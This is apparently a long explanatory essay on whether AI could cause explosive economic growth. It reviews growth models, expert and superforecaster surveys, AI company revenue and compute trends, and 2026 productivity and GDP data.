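K is the stock of everything people can build, including AI workers. Technology, A, also improves as the economy pays for more research. With λ/φ at 0.32, doubling research multiplies A by 2^0.32 in the long run, so doubling both K and research multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). If β + 0.32 is greater than 1, output more than doubles and growth accelerates.

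The table applies that rule to four economies. In the farming economy, people are one of the inputs that grow with output, because more food means more people.

| Economy | β | β + 0.32 | Output after doubling the inputs that grow with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with capital earning 35% of income | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.6 times |
| Farming, with land earning a third of income | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.0 times |
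| AI workers, with land and resources earning a tenth | 0.90 | 1.22 | 2.3 times |
| AI workers and no scarce inputs | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.5 times |

In the farming row, the old loop falls just short of the threshold for acceleration when we use a modern estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is a problem for the theory, which was originally meant to explain that acceleration. Ideas may have been easier to find in the past, or land less important. If either is true, the modern estimate of 0.32 and ancient history provide little evidence about each other.

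Even an economy of AI workers with no scarce inputs would accelerate slowly if this loop were all that changed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the yearly increase in output is proportional to Y^1.32, where Y is output, so the growth rate is proportional to Y^0.32 (a scale exponent of 0.32). Starting from 3% growth, the economy would need about 94 years to reach 30%.

A faster take-off comes from their second argument, which needs no new technology after AI itself. They set up a model in which investment adds both AI workers and ordinary equipment. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

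$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. From the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, and many rich countries have saved that much.

The estimate depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. People would have to save all their output to reach 30% growth if an AI worker cost $150,000, but only 4% if it cost $1,500. The $15,000 figure covers computing but not a robot body, so it suits office jobs better than construction or nursing.

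Another weak point of the model is how little equipment each AI worker has. The modeled economy grows fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to everything else, which leaves each AI worker with about $6,400 of buildings and machinery. An American worker today has about $420,000, according to the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use.

If each AI worker needed as much equipment as a person does, adding one would cost about $440,000. American output per worker is roughly $150,000 a year, so saving 20% of output would make the economy grow by about 7% a year, before allowing for wear and tear. AI workers could share equipment by working around the clock, and three shifts would raise growth to about 19% a year. How fast the economy grows therefore depends heavily on how easily plentiful workers can make up for scarce equipment.

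Trammell and Korinek, who review many growth models, also find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth on its own, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would speed up growth further, but automating research alone might not be enough to raise growth this much.

Very fast growth may not require full automation. In simulations described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of them. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

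### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most detailed argument for a slow acceleration. They divide production into many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do:

output of task i = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people, and machines then replace people completely in that task. But the economy needs every task, so more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. Whenever σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited.

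A small example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose an economy needs only office work and physical work, and office work accounts for a third of all costs. AI makes office work nearly free while the amount of physical work stays the same. If a is the amount of office work relative to the start and σ is 0.3, output relative to the start is

(⅓ × a^(−7/3) + ⅔)^(−3/7)

Doubling the amount of office work makes the bracket about 0.733 and raises output by 14%. An unlimited amount removes the first term altogether, but output still rises by only 19%. The result changes a great deal with σ:

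| Amount of office work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +14% | +20% | +24% | +26% |
| 10 times | +19% | +43% | +80% | +115% |
| Unlimited | +19% | +50% | +238% | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use the same method for software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3.

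Their main evidence for a low σ is that studies of how easily equipment replaces workers mostly find values below 1. They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% despite the enormous growth in computing power. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper.

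But the example holds the amount of physical work fixed, so the office workers whose work AI now does for free do nothing. If they could all move to physical work and do it as well as the people already there, the economy would have 1.5 times as much physical work, and output would rise by about 78% instead of 19%. Retraining takes time, and not every accountant would make a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably between the two. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can move to the remaining tasks.

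### Simulated paths

Jones and Tonetti fit the full model to American data since 1950. Machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because better machines help less and less when confined to the same tasks.

The paper then simulates future growth. More automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least fifty years in every version. If machines everywhere improve at their past average rate, growth speeds up very little, to 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, people would be 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

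If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, about a month after the draft, Jones gives 13% growth for 2040 in the same scenario.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do some tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which is 0.5% a year in the model. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower scenario, the two outcomes look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which one was coming.

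The slow scenario is also less stable than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, which is approximately

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At the past rate of 1.7%, the formula gives 0.98 and the full model gives 0.95. Growth eventually explodes only if the result is above 1. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to get there.

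A slightly higher automation rate, 1.8%, would raise the formula's value above 1. Half the rate would lower it to about 0.57 and give long-run growth of only 1.3%. Yet Jones and Tonetti measured the rate by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade, a method they call "heroic". It is a reasonable first attempt, but it can't establish whether the economy's true value is above or below 1.

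People who expect faster growth mostly dispute the pace of automation that Jones assumes. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. Coey notes that nothing in the weak-links model is specific to AI and doubts that it will persuade AI optimists. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that most economists' forecasts of slow growth implicitly predict that full automation won't happen. That prediction about technology may be right, but the weak-links model alone cannot justify it.

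### The next 15 years

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. A textbook model easily produces it if machines replace workers, because labour no longer limits growth. Moll and Imas dispute forecasts of growth above 10% a year only for the next 10 to 15 years.

They recommend thinking first about how rich people will be, and then about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, so they regard their baseline of 4–5% as already massive. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

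They argue that double-digit growth requires five things. First, automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. Second, people must keep spending heavily on the goods that AI produces. Third, someone must be able to buy the output, and firms must invest to make it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Fifth, AI must automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively.

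Total growth is an average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. If automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows by 20% a year, while everything else grows by 2%, the total grows by 11%. But as automated goods get cheaper, people may spend a larger share of their money on other things. If automated goods fall to a tenth of spending, the same growth rates give a total of 3.8%.

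The condition about research is less convincing, because Erdil and Besiroglu's second model reaches 30% growth with no technological progress, provided that AI workers are cheap enough. Rapid research progress would make double-digit growth more likely, but it isn't necessary.

In the two-task example, growth depends heavily on the pace of adoption. A gain of 78% spread over 15 years adds about 3.9 percentage points a year to growth, while the smaller gain of 19% adds about 1.2. Added to 2% growth, these gains would bring the total to roughly 3% to 6%, a range that includes Moll and Imas's baseline. If the 78% gain came within three years, growth would exceed 20% a year. Forecasters who agree about weak links could therefore still predict very different growth rates if they disagree about how quickly firms will reorganise.

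Moll and Imas have bet money that economic growth per person in the United States will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests a weaker claim than the one about 10%.

### What the AI forecast still takes from history

A forecast that specifies a mechanism for growth relies much less on the distant past. Neither Erdil and Besiroglu's equations nor Jones and Tonetti's include the number of earlier eras or the gaps between them.

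Long-run history gives some support to the link between people and ideas, mainly through Kremer's isolated regions and the slowdown that followed the fall in birth rates. But the forecast speed depends on numbers from much more recent data. The estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find and Jones and Tonetti's automation rate are both for the modern American economy. A forecaster who uses one of these models therefore still relies on history, but mostly on decades with good statistics.

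Economists could test some of these numbers further by replacing ChatGPT's judgments with factory records and job descriptions from the time. They could also check whether the share of spending on other goods fell after those goods became cheap, as it did for computers and for food as farms mechanised. Population growth is slowing in most of the world, so if the theory is right and AI contributes little to research, productivity growth should slow as well.

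No past economy shows what happens when machines do nearly all the work. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy warns that a model's simplifications may be harmless in the conditions it was built to explain but not far outside them. This warning applies to predictions that weak links will limit growth as well as to predictions of explosive growth, because estimates of σ come from economies in which people could always do the tasks that machines could not.

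## What forecasters conclude from the same history

Growth models cannot settle how much AI would speed up the economy, because nobody knows the values of their most important parameters. Forecasters have to use judgement, and several studies have collected these judgements from informed people as probabilities or growth rates.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and other large changes. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar subjects.

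In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. That pace would double the economy in five years. Output had to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year, so an ordinary rebound from a war or pandemic would not count.

In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Clancy reports that the median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The organisers tried hard to bring the two groups together. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate and to predict what the other group would say, which is difficult without understanding its best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, and the experts' was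 still 25%.

The Institute then recruited 22 people with opposing beliefs about AI for a longer exercise. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that only five AI specialists answered this question in the tournament, which makes the experts' 25% less reliable. In a survey afterwards, the median forecast was 5% among 23 AI specialists, 10% among 58 experts of all kinds, and 3% among 78 superforecasters. The superforecasters were still the most sceptical, but much of the tenfold gap in the tournament may come from which five specialists chose to answer.

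### Forecasts for three speeds of AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

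Respondents forecast American growth overall and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

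AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists assigned a probability of 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one.

The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth in American output. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
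|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between the overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. The economists' forecasts of growth in output per worker also rise from scenario to scenario. By 2050, they expect growth of 2% a year in the slow scenario, 3% in the moderate one and 4% in the rapid one.

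American growth averaged about 4.1% a year during the postwar boom from 1951 to 1973, slightly more than the median economist expects even with rapid AI. No group's median is close to 30%. The economists are much less sure about the rapid scenario, though. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 and found a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4%.

The economists expected modest growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, the same precedents Charles Jones uses. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

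Forecasts of modest growth in the rapid scenario depend heavily on these precedents. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can become explosive once machines can do nearly all human work at the same cost as people. An economist who expects 3.5% growth nearly two decades after such machines appear must think either that firms will adopt them very slowly or that the remaining human tasks will hold the economy back. Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption, but it could not help a factory owner in 1900 redesign the factory, as advanced AI might.

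The probabilities for the three scenarios will also become outdated sooner than the growth forecasts for each scenario. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

The survey's AI experts were only moderately more optimistic than its economists. Published forecasts differ far more. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compiles estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. According to Clancy, nearly all the economists in the compilation expect less than 3 points, while the AI insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30.

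If the economy ordinarily grows 2% a year, an extra 3 percentage points would make it about 1.6 times as large after ten years, and an extra 30 points would make it 16 times as large.

Cunningham thinks the two sides mostly agree about economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite, attributing only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts to differences between the AI scenarios. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights this result.

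A rough calculation shows why the share is so small. If the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and adds one percentage point to growth, uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12, to the variance. The middle 80% of the economists' pooled forecast distribution for 2030 runs from 0.7% to 4.6%, which implies a total variance of about 2.2 if the distribution is a bell curve. Uncertainty about the scenario therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance.

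If someone expected rapid AI to add 18 points to growth instead of one, the scenarios would account for most of the variance. The 5.2% figure therefore applies to people who think even very capable AI would change growth only a little, and may not apply to the insiders on Cunningham's list. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so disagreement about how AI improves after that is counted as disagreement about the economy.

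The tournament gives Karger and colleagues some support. Superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 at about three in four, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom judging whether it had arrived. If growth above 15% requires such AI, their 2.5% chance of that growth implies about a one in thirty chance that it would follow. Different people answered the two questions, so this ratio is only approximate. In late 2024, 166 people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered a similar question, which asked whether world GDP would grow by at least 30% in any of the next 15 years if human-level AI is developed. They put the chance at 59%, far higher than the superforecasters' implied one in thirty, even though the growth in question was twice as fast.

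### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models how the American economy could develop up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI. The assumptions vary in how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

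| Scenario | Growth in 2030 | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, and 12% of workers are unemployed. The paper gives the scenarios no probabilities and states that they are not predictions. Growth could be faster than modeled because the model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between AI and research, or slower because it leaves out recessions.

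People who compare these numbers with history disagree about whether the extreme scenario has a precedent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) finds none, while the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares the scenario to China's growth over the past quarter-century. But China usually grew by 10% a year or less, and it was catching up with richer economies, so Axios is closer to the truth for an economy already at the frontier.

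Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. Put through the model, the median answers give a result close to the substantial scenario, with output 8% higher by 2030, or roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year. But members of the public in Karger's survey, who forecast growth directly, expected total annual growth of only 2.4%.

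This comparison is loose because the samples and dates differ. Still, people asked to forecast growth probably start from recent growth and adjust it, while people asked about AI start from what AI can do. The wording of the question may therefore influence which baseline people use.

### Weak evidence and different starting points

Clancy, who has taken part in these debates for years, argues in his August 2026 essay that they change so few minds because the arguments are weak. People should revise their beliefs in proportion to the strength of the evidence. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. A reader who doesn't know which assumptions are right learns little from the model about which outcome to expect.

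Clancy admits this is partly a tautology, since it is easy to call an argument weak just because it failed to persuade. He thinks people's forecasts depend mainly on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much those starting beliefs matter. It multiplies the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. Evidence that is twice as likely raises a 2% probability (odds of 2 to 98) to about 4% (4 to 98), and a 25% probability (1 to 3) to 40% (2 to 3).

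| How many times more likely the evidence is if explosive growth is coming | Starting from 2% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 10 | 17% | 77% |
| 50 | 51% | 94% |

Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 2% chance and another gives it 25%. If both see evidence that doubles the odds, and both reason correctly, their estimates rise to about 4% and 40%, and the gap between them grows from 23 percentage points to 36. Raising the sceptic's estimate from 2% to 25% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 16.

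The historical record can support either a low or a high starting probability. Counting past jumps by the century gives a chance of slightly under 2% for a jump this century, while counting them by doublings of output gives about 28%. Moving from the first count to the second changes the odds as much as evidence with a Bayes factor of about 23. Both figures are for a jump of any size, so the chance of growth above 15% should be lower in each case. A forecaster who starts from 28% because growth has accelerated before cannot also count that acceleration as new evidence.

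People sometimes choose a low starting belief for a worse reason. In *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that they often demand extraordinary evidence for a claim just because it would have large consequences if true. Large consequences do not make a claim less likely, so a forecaster who starts at 2% should be able to defend that number with something like the count of centuries.

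Different starting beliefs do not fully explain the tournament results. The superforecasters moved from 5% to 2.5%, which roughly halved their odds. If the experts had read the arguments the same way, they would have moved from 25% to about 14%, but their median did not change. So few experts answered that this could be chance. If it is not, the two groups also disagreed about how strong the arguments were and even about which side the arguments favoured.

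Another possible explanation, from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when nobody will be able to check their answers for decades.

Broad public agreement can hide such differences. In July 2026, according to a Cato Institute podcast, economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen signed the statement on AI's possible economic effects. But the statement is about what AI *could* do, so someone who puts the chance of those effects at 3% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it.

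### The forecasters' record so far

Expert forecasts add no new observations to the historical record. If a hundred economists look at the same growth figures and all predict 2.5%, they are still relying on a single Industrial Revolution. Their forecasts are useful mainly where they know something the figures leave out, such as how quickly firms reorganise around a new technology.

The people surveyed may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and less often cited than those who did not, although weighting the answers for experience and region changed the results little. For the 2022 tournament, the organisers posted an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on a forum for people interested in such risks. Cunningham's list has a different bias,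 because people with striking views are more likely to publish them.

Most of the long-range growth forecasts can't be scored yet, but some shorter-term predictions can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

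Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

AI insiders have done well on some short-term questions. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, a summary of an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews, describes predictions for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford as very accurate, with most errors coming from underestimating AI companies' revenue. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that spending on AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. It was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

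This record is a good reason to take the insiders' forecasts of AI progress seriously, but it is weaker support for their growth forecasts, which also depend on how quickly other industries change. Matthews still does not expect growth of 30% a year. The next few years should provide a better test, since the three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model differ little until after 2027.

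## Whether current data show a new era beginning

Total economic growth would be one of the last measures to show a new era, because a fast-growing activity barely affects the total while it is small.

### A small sector growing at the future rate

Hanson suggests looking for processes that already grow at the speed the whole economy will later reach. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated world output. For industry, he points to the number of scientific journals, which doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double.

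Suppose some activity made up 0.05% of world output in 1750 and doubled every 15 years, while the rest doubled every 100 years. It would have reached 10% of output in the late 1880s. People would have had well over a century of warning if they had known which activity to watch.

It is hard to tell from current data whether a new era is beginning, because Hanson identified journals as an early sign of a past era only with hindsight. He also warns that many processes grow much faster than the economy but "almost always slow down" as its total size begins to limit them.

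In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano applies the same idea to AI. He imagines an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. Once it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. The sector's contribution is its share of output multiplied by its growth rate, so a tenth of the economy adds about 4 points if it doubles every two years and 10 points if it doubles every year.

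### Eight years from 0.05% to a tenth

OpenAI's yearly revenue of about $50 billion is a little under 0.05% of the world's roughly $110 trillion output. In the table, a sector starts at 0.05% of output and its share doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Sector's share of output at the end of the year | World growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
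| 2 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 20.7% |

The sector passes 10% during the eighth year. For the first four years it adds less than half a percentage point to growth, which is too little for official statistics to detect reliably. In its releases before *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% in July and 2.2% in September. That 0.7-point revision is larger than the sector's whole contribution in year 4. Ordinary growth figures therefore neither rule out the early years of a new era nor support the claim that one has begun, since they would look the same if the sector levelled off at 1%.

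The wait depends mostly on how fast the share grows.

| Growth of the sector's share | Years from 0.05% to 10% |
|---|---|
| Eightfold a year | 2.5 |
| Doubling every year | 7.6 |
| 50% a year | 13 |
| 25% a year | 24 |

The definition of the AI sector matters less. If every dollar of AI revenue supported five dollars of automated output, the starting share would be 0.25% instead of 0.05%. With yearly doubling, that would bring the date forward by only a little over two years.

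The calculation also assumes that the new sector adds to the rest of the economy. Total output would rise by less if the people AI replaced stayed idle, and bottlenecks elsewhere could keep AI's share of spending small.

### Revenue and computing capacity

AI revenue grew far faster in the first half of 2026 than in the first table. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown over six months at an annual rate of 700%, or eightfold a year. Anthropic alone was growing at 8,400% a year and had reached an annualised $47 billion in May. At that pace its revenue would match the size of today's world economy in early 2028, so its growth was certain to slow, though it was unclear when.

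OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Revenue that doubles every year would have grown by about 12% in those two months.

OpenAI's revenue is weak evidence about AI as a whole. Its sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September, but customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2, and some of the spending may have gone to Anthropic, which now has higher revenue. The revenue measure is also volatile because it combines subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. But in July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track for combined revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would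 need about $150 billion to reach that total, more than three times its May figure.

Computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every seven months, so it roughly triples each year. Computing power used to get around 30% cheaper each year, but the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July. Since the price rose despite the growth in supply, demand must be growing even faster.

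A new era would probably start this way, but so would an ordinary boom that is about to hit a limit. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Chipmakers can get more computing from each machine as designs improve. Still, if AI's share of the economy grew at about 20% a year, it would take decades to reach 10%. Computing capacity is also only an input, and its past growth did not change the economy's growth rate.

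### How much people use AI at work

Surveys differ on whether AI use is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that one recent series shows the use of generative AI for work falling, while two others show it still rising towards 50%. American firms use AI more than firms elsewhere but expect only slight increases, whereas British, German and Australian firms expect larger ones.

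Most use of AI at work is light. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 5.7% of work hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. An OECD survey described in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of people use AI for work daily and most firms with AI have not reorganised their work around it.

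Slow reorganisation by firms helps explain why AI has not yet had a large effect, just as it helps explain why electricity took time to affect factories. But we can't use it to predict whether firms will reorganise around AI in three years or in thirty.

Work hours are a poor measure of automation. An hour someone spends writing a report with AI counts as AI use, but if AI writes the report alone, there is no work hour to count. In an economy like the one Christiano describes, people could spend fewer hours using AI while the automated sector grew.

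### Building data centres and producing with them

World growth is close to its usual pace. The OECD expects 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). In September it forecast 2.9% for 2026, so its estimate for a nearly finished year rose 0.3 points in three months.

These totals reflect both a large shock and a large boom. The war with Iran has slowed growth by raising energy prices, while heavy spending on AI has supported it. An IMF official quoted in The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) says world growth would have fallen to 2.5% if governments and companies had not drawn on reserves and found other suppliers.

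That spending is mostly investment. National accounts count a data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not the computers inside ever produce anything useful. A country can therefore grow faster because it is building for AI, even if AI has not yet made anyone more productive.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, or some 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and use the amount of investment to estimate how large a productivity boom the firms must expect. This is a clever way to measure expectations, since companies have more to lose from being wrong than survey respondents do. But investors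 have been wrong before, and American digital investment is now a larger share of the economy than it was at the peak of the dot-com boom.

American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that spending was up 37.4% on information processing equipment and 9.6% on software. Many of the chips are imported, so part of the growth appears in the countries that make them rather than in America. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports a forecast of 10.7% growth for Taiwan this year. A rich economy can therefore still grow at a double-digit rate, but Taiwan is doing so by selling hardware to other countries' data centres, which the whole world can't do.

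AI investment has also displaced other investment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, were rising at 13.1% a year. These increases are a sign of scarcity and make automation more expensive for every other business.

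### American productivity

If AI were already producing a great deal, labour productivity (output per hour of work) should be rising faster. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter but was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

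Productivity growth looks like it has accelerated when compared with the unusually weak period before it, but it has only returned to about its average since 1947, which is 2.1% a year according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The improvement since 2019 also includes years before many firms used generative AI.

Some economists already credit AI with part of recent productivity growth. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noticed that output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment there fell. He accepts that the first job cuts probably reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic, but he thinks AI is contributing a lot because the cuts have continued through a boom.

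Brown may well be right about those industries, where programmers use AI heavily. A new era could start in one sector and spread, but it has not spread to manufacturing, where productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The gains in information industries are also what one would expect from an ordinary technology that is good at programming.

### Nordhaus's tests and the 2026 update

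The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed a more formal approach. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what economists should see if machines were about to take over production and make growth accelerate sharply. Six things should be true:

- Machines can easily replace workers, with an elasticity of substitution above 1.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Owners of capital receive a rising share of income.
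- The stock of capital is growing faster than output, and the gap is widening.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- Official statistics are missing a growing amount of productivity growth.

Only capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital clearly pointed towards a singularity, and both were rising slowly. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises the paper as concluding that there will be no singularity before 2100.

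In Nordhaus's simulations, growth passes 20% a year when capital takes about 80% of income. American workers now receive about 53% of business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. If the remaining 47% rose by half a percentage point a year, roughly the pace Nordhaus found after 2000, it would reach 80% in the early 2090s. That date assumes the trend continues in a straight line.

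But a straight-line forecast underestimates the growth of a sector that keeps doubling. In the first table, the sector's share of output rises by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year over the first five years. At that rate, it would take another 27 years to reach a tenth of output, but it actually takes less than three. Nordhaus's tests showed that the economy of the 2010s was not already transforming, but they could not show how much warning there would be before a transformation.

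The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use, to make 12. It drops the ease of replacing workers and the missing productivity growth because good regular estimates are hard to get. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because an economy of highly productive machines might need less capital per unit of output rather than more.

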